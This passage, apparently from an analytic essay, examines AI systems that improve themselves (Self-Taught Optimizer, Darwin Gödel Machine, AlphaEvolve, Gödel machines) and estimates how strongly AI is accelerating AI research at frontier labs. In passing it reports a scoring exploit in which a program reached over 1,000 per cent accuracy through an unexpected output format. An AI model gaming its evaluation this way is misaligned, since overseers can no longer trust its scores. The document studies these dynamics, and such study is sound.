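In the main task, each string of ten bits had a label showing whether the number of ones in certain secret positions was odd or even, but some of the labels were wrong. The program had to predict the labels of new strings. With GPT-4, the starting improver averaged about 61 per cent, and the average over five runs rose during the first three rounds.

Zelikman and colleagues then tested one of the better improvers, produced after four rounds, on five tasks that had not been used to develop it.

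| Task | Score with the starting improver | Score after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Matching string grids | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to places | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Satisfying logical formulas (3-SAT) | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Splitting a network (maximum cut) | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| The bit puzzle with no wrong labels | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The improver had evidently gained some general methods of searching for solutions. GPT-4's suggestions included keeping a list of the best attempts so far and improving a program one function at a time. But the gains range from 1.5 to 54 points, so no single figure describes how much better the improver became.

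With weaker models, scores fell as the loop ran. GPT-3.5 started slightly ahead of GPT-4, at 65 per cent, but its average score dropped over the rounds, and only 3 of its 25 runs improved by 3 per cent or more. Some of its changes did little harm to a short puzzle solution but badly damaged the improver's longer code. Mixtral, an open model, declined more slowly because most of its edits were trivial, such as better documentation. The map is the same for all three models, so whether the loop helped or hurt depended on the language model, which the loop couldn't change.

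The design also made bad rounds hard to recover from, because it kept only one improver at a time and a damaged improver had to repair itself. In some GPT-3.5 runs, the selected improver returned whatever program it received unchanged, and progress stopped.

These results cover only half of a push test. They show that a better improver writes better puzzle solvers, but as Zelikman and colleagues point out, it is not necessarily better at improving itself. The scoring also had a flaw similar to one Lenat had encountered. In an early version, a program could score over 1,000 per cent accuracy by returning its predictions in an unexpected format.

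### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the missing comparison in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). Their system improves coding agents, programs that let a language model read, write and run code. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing whole files. Most of the work used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model.

Each round starts with a parent chosen from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores and few offspring are more likely to be chosen, but every agent without a perfect score has some chance. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the records of the parent's failures and proposes one new feature. The parent then adds the feature to a copy of its own code. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive with its test score.

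After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems from SWE-bench, up from 20 per cent for the first agent. SWE-bench is a collection of real faults in open-source software. The best agent could view a file by line and replace a single piece of text, and it made several attempts at a problem before choosing between them. The next table compares this run with three others and includes a second test, Polyglot, which uses exercises in several programming languages.

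| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, latest agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

(On the whole of Polyglot, the full system went from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.)

The third row is the most useful for estimating loop strength. The first agent modified all the others, so better agents never did the modifying. This version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, nearly two thirds of the full system's gain. If the other 11 points came from feedback, the loop multiplied the direct gain by about 1.6. That requires a loop strength of about 0.37, using the arithmetic from programs A and B. The same calculation for Polyglot gives about 0.42.

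These figures are rough. Percentage points on a test are not equal units of ability, and the full run might have gained more after round 80, which would make the loop stronger than 0.4. But a full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, compared with $10,000 for the run with a fixed improver, so some of the extra gain may come from extra spending. Luck is a less likely explanation on Polyglot, where three full runs averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3.

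Zhang and colleagues also counted how many of the new agents could still edit code. The share was 51 per cent in the full system and 32.5 per cent in the version with a fixed improver, which is more direct evidence that the later agents had become better at modifying agents. But the share was also 32.5 per cent in the version without an archive, even though its agents modified themselves. Self-modification helped only when the system could go back to a good ancestor after a bad change.

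Zhang and colleagues also tested changing the language model instead of the agent. When they switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent's score on SWE-bench went from 20 to 19 per cent, while the best agent's rose from 50 to 59.5. The better model helped only with the improved tools, so a test using the original agent alone would have missed its benefit. The effect isn't universal, since the best agent from the Polyglot run, which had developed with a different model, added only about one point to each of the two Claude models' scores.

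With a fixed improver, the gains tapered off early. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the full system would have kept improving, but they point to the model's limited reasoning and the cost of a two-week run as limits. The loop couldn't alter the model, the tests or the method of choosing parents. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) draws the system's boundary in the same place, with the agents' code and the archive inside and the model and test results outside.

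### Changing the improvement procedure or the weights

Later systems score much higher. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists scores of 56.7 per cent for the Huxley-Gödel Machine and 78.3 per cent for the Mendel Gödel Machine on a 60-problem sample of SWE-bench. But the three systems used different language models, so the scores don't show that the loops got stronger.

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that the Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by how well all its descendants perform. This avoids the Darwin version's weak assumption that the best coder is also the best improver. It is also much closer to what a push test should measure, since an average coder may have excellent descendants. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changed how agents learn from failure. Earlier systems based each change on a single failed attempt, while this one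 can compare attempts at several problems, or attempts by agents from different lines of descent. Human researchers designed both of these better search procedures, and the loops had no way to invent them.

*Hyperagents* (2026) describes a version of the Darwin system that can edit this procedure. This version combines the agent that does the task and the agent that plans the modifications in one program, any part of which can be changed. This matters most outside programming, because a better coding agent is plausibly better at rewriting code, but an agent that gets better at, say, grading essays has no obvious advantage in improving itself.

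*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports the clearest push test so far, on a system called AIDE². An inner agent does AI research tasks, such as making code perform better on some measure, and an outer agent rewrites the inner one to make it more efficient at research. The outer agent repeatedly found improvements in the original loop, which ran for eight days according to *From Vanishing Gradients to Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). The researchers then put one of the improved agents into the outer role, as the test requires. It also found improvements, but the results were too noisy to show whether it was better at this than the strong agent they compared it with, and more runs would have cost too much. The return link could therefore be zero or fairly strong.

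Some systems also change the model's weights. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) used one agent to update both the weights and the surrounding code of another, and did better on three benchmarks than by changing the code alone. The two agents improve each other only if the second, or something learned from it, also makes the first a better improver. In *Harness-S* (2026), a model's weights change in response to its own failures, and the new weights affect which examples it learns from next. But people chose the training algorithm and the checks on the model's answers, and those stay fixed.

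Changing the weights therefore doesn't by itself create a stronger loop. *HELIX* (2026), which describes a system that develops a model and its surrounding code together, suggests asking which parts of the system carry over into the next round. If the new weights only improve performance on the task, and someone else's model still designs the training, the system is no better at making further improvements.

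### AlphaEvolve and AlphaChip

Google has built two loops that include parts of its ordinary business. AlphaEvolve, from 2025, uses Gemini language models to improve computer programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains the procedure. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an automatic way to score it. The models propose changes, the system tests them, and the best correct programs become examples for the next proposals.

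Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made one of the core routines used in training Gemini 23 per cent faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so this is a real loop. But judging from these figures, the routine took up only about a twentieth of training time, so even eliminating it would shorten training by only about 5 per cent.

Very little of that 1 per cent saving helps AlphaEvolve find further savings. Suppose, generously, that a model with 1 per cent more training is 1 per cent better at finding them. The next search would then save 1.01 per cent of training time instead of 1 per cent, so the extra gain would be about a hundredth of the original one. People also do much of the work, and training Gemini faster doesn't shorten the time they need. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the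 constraints and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

AlphaChip arranges the blocks of circuitry on a chip so that the wires between them are short. Google has used it to help lay out several generations of the chips that train its AI models. In 2024 the company reported that AlphaChip's layouts for the latest generation used about 6 per cent less wire than its engineers' layouts. Some outside researchers dispute how well AlphaChip compares with other layout software.

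If 6 per cent less wire made the chip 6 per cent faster, and 6 per cent more computing made AlphaChip 6 per cent better at saving wire, its next saving would be nearly 6.4 per cent instead of 6. The extra saving would be about a seventeenth of the original one, and it would come only after Google had designed and made another generation of chips. This is a ceiling, and the real fraction must be much smaller, because wire length is only one of many things that affect a chip's speed, and AlphaChip needs so little computing by the standards of modern AI that faster chips hardly help it.

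Both systems are useful tools in weak loops, according to the push test. Many such savings together might still noticeably speed up a whole laboratory.

### Proof instead of testing

All these systems try a change and keep it if it seems to work. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber instead proposed a program that changes itself only after proving that the change is useful. It begins with a goal and a set of axioms describing its own code and hardware, then searches systematically through possible proofs. When it finds a proof that a rewrite serves the goal better than continuing to search, it makes the rewrite. It can replace any of its code this way, including the part that looks for proofs.

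Schmidhuber shows that any rewrite a Gödel machine makes to itself is globally optimal, given its axioms. A program that accepts every small improvement can get stuck with a design that no small change will improve, even though a very different design would be better. A Gödel machine avoids this because it must first prove that making the rewrite is better than waiting for the alternatives it might find.

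The guarantee does not cover how fast the machine improves. Even if the machine proves each change useful, its gains could get smaller each time until its performance levels off. It could also search for years without proving anything.

In practice the proofs are the obstacle. Zhang and colleagues give the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent, which may help in one setup but confuse an agent working in another. Proving that the tool helps would require axioms describing how a language model with billions of weights behaves on tasks nobody has seen yet, and better theorem-proving software wouldn't supply those axioms. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) also proves that no general procedure can decide whether a modification is an improvement, and observes that builders of practical systems have settled for statistical evidence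 instead.

A proof requirement would also rule out some useful experiments. On the way to its best SWE-bench agent, the Darwin Gödel Machine twice produced an agent that scored lower than its parent. Both times it kept the weaker agent and built later changes on it. A Gödel machine could have taken those steps only if it had first proved that they would lead to a better agent.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine paper partly connects the two approaches. It proves that, under certain assumptions, knowing exactly how well an agent's descendants will do would be enough to imitate a Gödel machine. The practical version has to estimate this from the descendants it has already produced, so it loses the guarantee.

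### Which of them are seed AIs?

Yudkowsky defines a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. None of the working systems meets this definition. The Gödel machine comes closest, if searching for proofs about code counts as understanding it, but it exists only as a theoretical design.

Eurisko was allowed to edit almost everything, but it broke its control code whenever it tried to edit it. The Self-Taught Optimizer and the Darwin Gödel Machine can edit code sensibly, but they rely on a language model that they cannot change. Zelikman and colleagues say that the Self-Taught Optimizer is not full recursive self-improvement for this reason. Systems that train their own weights change the model, but people supply the training method. AlphaEvolve and AlphaChip mainly improve things other than themselves.

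Yudkowsky's weaker requirement, that the improver itself should get better, is harder to apply. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang say that no deployed system has convincingly met it. The Darwin Gödel Machine seems to be a small exception if the boundary goes around the agents' code, because the system did better when improved agents made the changes. If the boundary also includes the language model, the most capable part of the improver did not change.

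Zhang and colleagues would like a future version to rewrite the program that trains its own language model. That would bring the missing part inside the loop, but every round might then need a new training run. They left this out of the current version partly because training takes so much computing.

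## Measuring the links at a frontier laboratory

An analyst can't rerun a year at Anthropic or OpenAI with the AI models frozen, so they have to estimate each link separately and multiply the results.

In the core feedback loop on the laboratory map, better algorithms produce more capable models, which then add to the laboratory's effort to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues reduce this loop to three numbers and try to estimate them.

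### Three numbers for one loop

Let A be algorithmic efficiency and C the capability of the models. Let R be research effort, which combines the researchers, the AI models that work for them and the computing they use for experiments. If the elasticities are constant, then

dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

where λ is the percentage by which discovery speeds up when research effort rises by 1 per cent, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. More capable models add to research effort, so let R grow as C^a. Better algorithms make models more capable, so let C grow as A^c. Substituting both gives

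dA/dt = A^(1−β+λac)

Percentage growth rises if this exponent is greater than one, which means that λac must be greater than β. Dividing by β gives the condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

(λ/β) · a · c > 1

The first factor, λ/β, is the return to research, which Forethought calls r. The second, a, is how strongly research effort responds to capability, and the third, c, is how strongly capability responds to algorithms. Their product is the strength of this loop, and it serves the same purpose as the dominant eigenvalue when only one quantity builds up over time. The boundary here excludes revenue and chip purchases, partly because Cunningham and colleagues expect those loops to be slower.

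Combining people, AI models and experiments into one quantity relies on the strong assumption that an hour of effort runs into the same diminishing returns whoever supplies it. This assumption lets the analyst use the history of human research to predict what AI researchers will achieve.

### Filling in the numbers

If efficiency has grown by a steady percentage each year, the growth in research effort must have just offset the growing difficulty. The return to research is then the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

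Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that efficiency triples every year. To measure the growth of effort, they average the growth of each input, weighted by its share of research spending, because a company that minimizes its costs will spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes. Nobody outside the laboratories knows these shares, but they hardly matter for this period. Staff numbers at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold, so effort roughly tripled every year whatever the weights. Since efficiency and effort grew at about the same rate, the return is about 1.

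Measuring how capability responds to better algorithms requires a scale for capability. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research organization Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Across the models in Epoch's data, tripling the training compute is associated with a gain of about seven points, or 6.5 points for each natural-log unit of compute. The response to algorithms is also 6.5 under the further assumption that better algorithms and more compute have the same effect on a model.

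These two numbers determine the value the third must reach to meet the condition. One more index point takes about 15 per cent more algorithmic efficiency (1 divided by 6.5). At a return of 1, the laboratory needs about 15 per cent more research effort to keep efficiency growing at the same percentage rate. The loop sustains itself only if the extra point of capability adds that much effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had raised its research productivity by 15 per cent.

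Cunningham and colleagues found almost no evidence on how much each point adds to productivity, so they made a rough calculation. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025, studies hadn't shown conclusively that AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey about another recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff estimated that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded.

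That is below 15 per cent, and it makes the loop strength about 0.56. On these figures, improvements feed back strongly, but each round still returns less than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also think the response per point is rising, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

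### How easily the verdict changes

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change to the calculation | Loop strength |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| Staff became twice as productive, not four times | 0.28 |
| The fourfold gain applies only to human work, a third of research effort | 0.19 |
| The return to research is 1.9 | 1.07 |
| The last 4 of the 16 points brought half of the gain | 1.13 |
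| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year | 1.18 |

All of these changes are plausible. The tenfold figure comes from a 2026 estimate that covers the whole process of making a model, while the threefold one covers only the first stage of training. Salaries were about a third of the cost of developing some earlier models. For the fifth row, suppose productivity doubled over the first twelve points and doubled again over the last four. The average would still be 9 per cent a point, but each of the last four points would have added about 19 per cent, and the loop would already be above the threshold. The central estimate is reasonable, but we can't use it to say with much confidence which side of the threshold a laboratory is on.

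The return to research has been studied the most. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, a 2025 Forethought report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines it. Their estimates, like those of earlier work, imply that software research couldn't have kept accelerating on its own while only people did it. The report mainly examines what happens once AI does all of it. Software that is 1 per cent more efficient then supplies roughly 1 per cent more AI researchers on the same chips, so the last two factors multiply to about 1, and research keeps accelerating on its own only if r exceeds 1.

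Forethought's central estimate of 1.2 would pass that test. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which Eth and Davidson also co-wrote with many others, cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. These estimates are compatible with a loop strength of 0.56 because they concern a later stage, when research is fully automated. In the calibration for 2026, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.56 per cent to research effort. With r at 1.2, the present loop has a strength of about 0.7, and a fully automated one would have a strength of 1.2. Forethought's range runs from 0.4, at which the loop would fade even after full automation, to 3.6, at which it would already have passed the threshold.

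The second factor can also be estimated without relying on self-reported productivity. Suppose a laboratory can get more AI research either by running more copies of a model or by using a better model. Older studies of this trade-off imply that a one-point gain on the index adds about as much research as running 15 to 30 per cent more copies. Multiplying that percentage by the share of research spending that goes on running AI then gives the response of research effort to capability.

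If running AI takes a tenth of the research budget, a point adds at most 3 per cent to research effort, and the loop strength is about 0.2. Even with the higher figure, AI would have to take about half of the budget to reach the threshold at a return of 1, and with the lower figure no share would be enough. This method gives a much weaker loop than the survey does, but it relies on old studies and assumes that laboratories spend their money sensibly. Spending is also changing fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

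### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside look at a laboratory's loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, also employs Cunningham, so the calibration and this assessment come from connected groups. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR placed the equivalent of two and a half full-time people in the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen members of staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

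METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. The main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

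Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said the difference could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic's benchmarks are also running out of hard questions, which makes recent progress harder to measure.

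METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. If the figure is 80 per cent, progress would have been about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help, and AI raised it to twice the old pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life".

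The result about compute suggests that algorithmic progress sped up by more than overall progress did. Suppose Anthropic had matched the industry, with algorithmic efficiency tripling each year and training compute growing about 4.5-fold. Compute would then have accounted for more than half of its progress on the index. If compute's contribution didn't speed up, algorithms must now be improving about 3.4 times as fast as before for overall progress to be twice as fast. Even METR's lower figure of 1.4 would mean that algorithmic progress had nearly doubled in speed. This calculation assumes that compute and algorithms have the same effect on the index, and Anthropic's own figures may differ from the industry's.

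Readers can't check any of this against the company's data. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's account, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR wrote that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold secrets that might help its competitors move faster. METR listed what it had seen but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. An outsider would first need the rate of algorithmic progress to calculate the return to research.

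The redacted material might not have settled the matter anyway. METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to interpret it. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

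I find it more reassuring that Anthropic's own estimate was close.

 

The company said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and that it had become less confident of this because its tests were saturating (Benzinga, 2026). According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below a factor of two, and METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

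Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling in the pace of progress as a warning threshold. According to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company crosses the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI's automation of research is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the company's July models had crossed it, while agreeing that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the review or see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

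This threshold is about the pace of progress, while the three-factor condition is about how that pace responds to a further gain in capability. A laboratory that reaches twice its old pace could stay there for years or go on to a much faster one. METR's estimate is good evidence that the return link from models to research is no longer negligible, but it doesn't show whether the loop strength is above one.

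### Code, supervision and the choice of experiments

Anthropic publishes more figures about its own automation than most rivals. Chan and colleagues cite the company's report that AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says engineers contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

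Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, estimated how much eight times as much code would raise a researcher's output. He assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before 2025, and found that output more than doubled in every standard economic model he tried. If coding has an elasticity of 0.5 in research, for example, eight times as much code multiplies output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Others at METR disagree, and the assumption about quality is the obvious weak point. Code takes much less effort to produce when nobody has to type it, so engineers may keep long programs that they would once have shortened, or write tools they will use only once.

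Engineers at one company were already producing eight times as much code, but METR found that progress there was only about twice as fast as before. Code volume is therefore a poor guide to progress.

Anthropic's estimate of how much research Claude leads is closer to what a forecaster wants. Chan and colleagues report that, by this estimate, the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic explained in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development that it made the estimate using ratings from its own models, so the AI helped grade its own share of the work.

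Suppose the ratings are right and the AI's 26 per cent of the work takes people no time. If they spend the time they save on the remaining work, research goes about 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead. It could be smaller if the AI is doing experiments that nobody would otherwise have done, which raise its share without replacing researchers' work. The speed at which the AI's share changed is more informative than its level. The share rose from 1 to 26 per cent in five months, which is hard to reconcile with a constant response to capability and supports Cunningham and colleagues' view that the response is rising.

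Research also involves deciding what to try next, and some evidence suggests that AI is getting better at this. Anthropic compared the choices that human researchers and Claude made at decision points in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview beat the researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025.

Other comparisons with people gave mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues looked at recent system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models. They found that AI generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimization problem, but rarely solved complex debugging problems. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

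None of these results can be converted directly into research effort. A 64 per cent win rate measures how often the model chose better, but not how much time its choices saved. A laboratory that needs both optimization and debugging may gain little from an AI that is good at only one of them. The gain also depends on how much a shortage of experimental compute limits the rest of the research.

### Asking the researchers

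Nobody has measured research effort directly, so much of the evidence comes from asking people how much AI helps them. In METR's (2026) survey of technical workers in early 2026, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and 3 times as fast. The gap makes sense because people use a fast tool for jobs that weren't worth doing slowly. A forecast based on the speed figure would make the loop more than 50% stronger than a forecast based on even the highest figure for value.

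The survey's respondents also remembered a gain of 1.3 times in March 2025, reported 2 times in March 2026 and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. That is an increase of 54 per cent in the first year and 25 per cent in the second. If models gain at least as many index points in the second year, their answers imply that the response per point will fall by about half, which is the opposite of what Cunningham and colleagues expect. But people are bad at forecasting exponential trends, and perhaps few of the respondents had a frontier laboratory in mind.

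METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. METR suspects that they remembered its earlier finding that AI helped less than it seemed to. In that trial, early-2025 tools made experienced programmers slower. METR (2026) tried to repeat it with newer tools, but many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those who stayed were probably the ones AI helped least, so the trial would underestimate the gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and couldn't measure working time reliably for people who ran several agents at once.

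METR (2026) criticized the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The choice of average can matter as much as any of these problems. A LessWrong post by wunan quotes a survey of heavy users of an earlier Claude model, in which the median gain was twofold but the mean was over threefold. A few very high estimates can therefore raise the mean enough to make a laboratory appear much closer to the threshold.

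Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that the fourfold figure in the calibration is very unlikely to be literally true. If it were, Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and giving it up to have every technical employee work four times as fast, including in thinking and meetings. If the true multiplier is closer to two, the loop strength in the calibration halves.

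### When something else produces the acceleration

Even an accurate measure of faster progress can give the wrong loop strength if another input grew at the same time. The response of research effort to capability is an elasticity, so it must be measured with the other inputs held fixed, including the number of copies of the model. But laboratories have been using better models and running far more copies of them. Suppose the extra copies accounted for half of the percentage gain per point behind the fourfold increase. Better models would then have added about 4 per cent a point, and the loop strength would be 0.28. The rest of the gain would have come from a larger computing budget, and would stop growing if the budget did.

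Growing inputs can also distort estimates of the return to research. The ratio of efficiency growth to effort growth is exact only while progress is steady. When progress speeds up, as METR thinks it has, the ratio understates the true return because efficiency has not yet fully responded to the larger effort. But an analyst who leaves out the rapid growth in AI labour will underestimate the growth of effort and so overestimate the return. Cunningham and colleagues list measuring returns outside steady growth as future work.

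Human discoveries can also cause acceleration. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used in the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Human researchers developed that method, so this acceleration is poor evidence for the loop. Reasoning models are a less convincing explanation of METR's result, because they first appeared in late 2024, well inside METR's baseline period.

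An industry's total revenue can grow at an increasing rate even when no company's does. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, shows that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, the overall growth rate moved towards Anthropic's, without either company needing to grow faster. Revenue pays for chips, so anyone who mistook this acceleration for a strengthening loop would also overestimate the financial link.

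### The missing data

The laboratories already have most of the numbers that would narrow the range. The table lists the main items that Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish.

| Data | What it would help to estimate |
|---|---|
| Training compute of each model since 2024 | Growth in algorithmic efficiency |
| Research spending on staff, experiments, data and running AI, year by year | Growth in research effort, and AI's weight in it |
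| Algorithmic gains at several sizes of training run | Whether algorithms and compute really have the same effect on capability |
| Share of technical advances that AI produced | How much models contribute to research |

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report such figures in a standard form, to officials and independent auditors if not to the public. Confidential reporting would partly address Anthropic's worry about helping competitors. An easier first step would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing, and with both. If doubling either one alone adds little but doubling both adds a lot, each limits how much the other can add.

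The response of research effort to capability is the hardest number to get from company records, and an experiment would be the best way to measure it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomized trial of the benefit from extra capability. A laboratory could give some teams its newest model and others an older one, with the same computing budget for both. Comparing models one point apart would not work, because research output is too unpredictable for the trial to distinguish a 9 per cent gain from a 15 per cent one. With models eight points apart, teams using the newer one would get about twice as much done if each point adds 9 per cent, and about three times as much if each adds 15 per cent. If the laboratory could persuade half the teams to use the older model, a few dozen teams might be enough to tell those results apart.

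## Finding the bottlenecks, delays and ceilings

A measurement of loop strength describes a laboratory at the time of measurement. The loop may weaken later because reviewers fall behind, experiments run short of computing power, or the easy discoveries run out. A loop can also be strong but slow, if each improvement takes a long time to feed back into the loop. These weaknesses lead to different forecasts, and most of the weaknesses leave signs in a laboratory's records.

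### What survives the trip round the loop

In epidemiology, the reproduction number is the average number of people whom each infected person infects. Burtsev defines a similar number for AI research:

R = χa/σ

Here a is the percentage by which research productivity could rise when AI gets 1 per cent better at research. The term χ is the operational closure from the discussion of boundaries, the fraction of that gain that survives testing and integration and reaches the next model. The term σ is how much harder research gets with each 1 per cent of progress. R plays the same role as loop strength, and small gains grow from one development cycle to the next when R is above one.

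Suppose, with invented figures, that a is 2, χ is 0.6 and σ is 1, so R is 1.2. The AI agents then propose far more changes than the reviewers can check. χ falls to 0.45 and R to 0.9, although the models are as good as before and research is no harder. The laboratory would see a growing queue of untested changes and a falling share of AI proposals reaching the next model. Burtsev expects this kind of backlog as volume rises, because human review, experiments and secure computers all have limited capacity.

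If one of two identical laboratories finds a slightly better method today, R describes what happens to its lead over the other. The lead grows with time if R is above one. It shrinks if R is below one, even if both laboratories are advancing quickly.

Fast progress doesn't prove that R is above one. In Burtsev's basic model, extra money doesn't change R, because a laboratory that doubles its budget gets feedback sooner but also uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

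It is just as easy to miss that a laboratory has crossed the threshold. Suppose R is 1.1, an improvement takes half a year to come back, and each year's progress makes further research about 1.65 times as hard. A small lead then takes nearly 18 years to double, so nobody would notice the crossing on a chart of benchmark scores. Burtsev therefore recommends estimating the gain and the difficulty over several development cycles instead of relying on the slope of the chart.

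### The limit set by delay

When R is above one, more research effort makes a lead grow faster, but only up to a limit. Burtsev shows that if an improvement takes time τ to return as a better successor, the lead's growth rate approaches ln R/τ as research speeds up. At that limit, each pass through the loop multiplies the lead by R and takes time τ, which more research does not shorten.

With R at 1.5 and a delay of half a year, the limit is about 0.81 a year, so a lead takes at least about ten months to double. The table uses the same starting difficulty as the last example.

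| Pace of research | Time for a lead to double |
|---|---|
| Starting pace | 45 months |
| 10 times as fast | 14 months |
| 100 times as fast | 10.7 months |
| No limit on pace | 10.3 months |

The first tenfold increase saves 31 months and the second saves about three and a half months. For a laboratory near this limit, extra staff and computing would do little to make gains compound faster, but a shorter development cycle would still help. Halving the delay to three months would halve the minimum doubling time to about five months.

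A constant R and a constant delay also rule out explosive growth. In this example, a lead can grow at most 2.25-fold a year. Growth can accelerate beyond that only if R keeps rising or the cycle keeps getting shorter, which is why Ord doubts models that reach infinity.

The half-year delay is Burtsev's assumption, and a real laboratory has many delays. A better tool for coding agents might be in use the next morning, while a new training method has to wait for the next big training run.

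### Waiting for the next model

Training runs can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly AI software might improve after full automation if there were no bottlenecks, using the average of estimates for three areas of AI research. The first doubling of software quality would take four and a half months, and each later doubling would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

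By then, however, a doubling takes only about two weeks. If the pattern continued, the formula would reach infinity less than two months later, before a three-month training run begun then could finish. So the pattern can't continue that far unless laboratories find a way to improve their models without long training runs.

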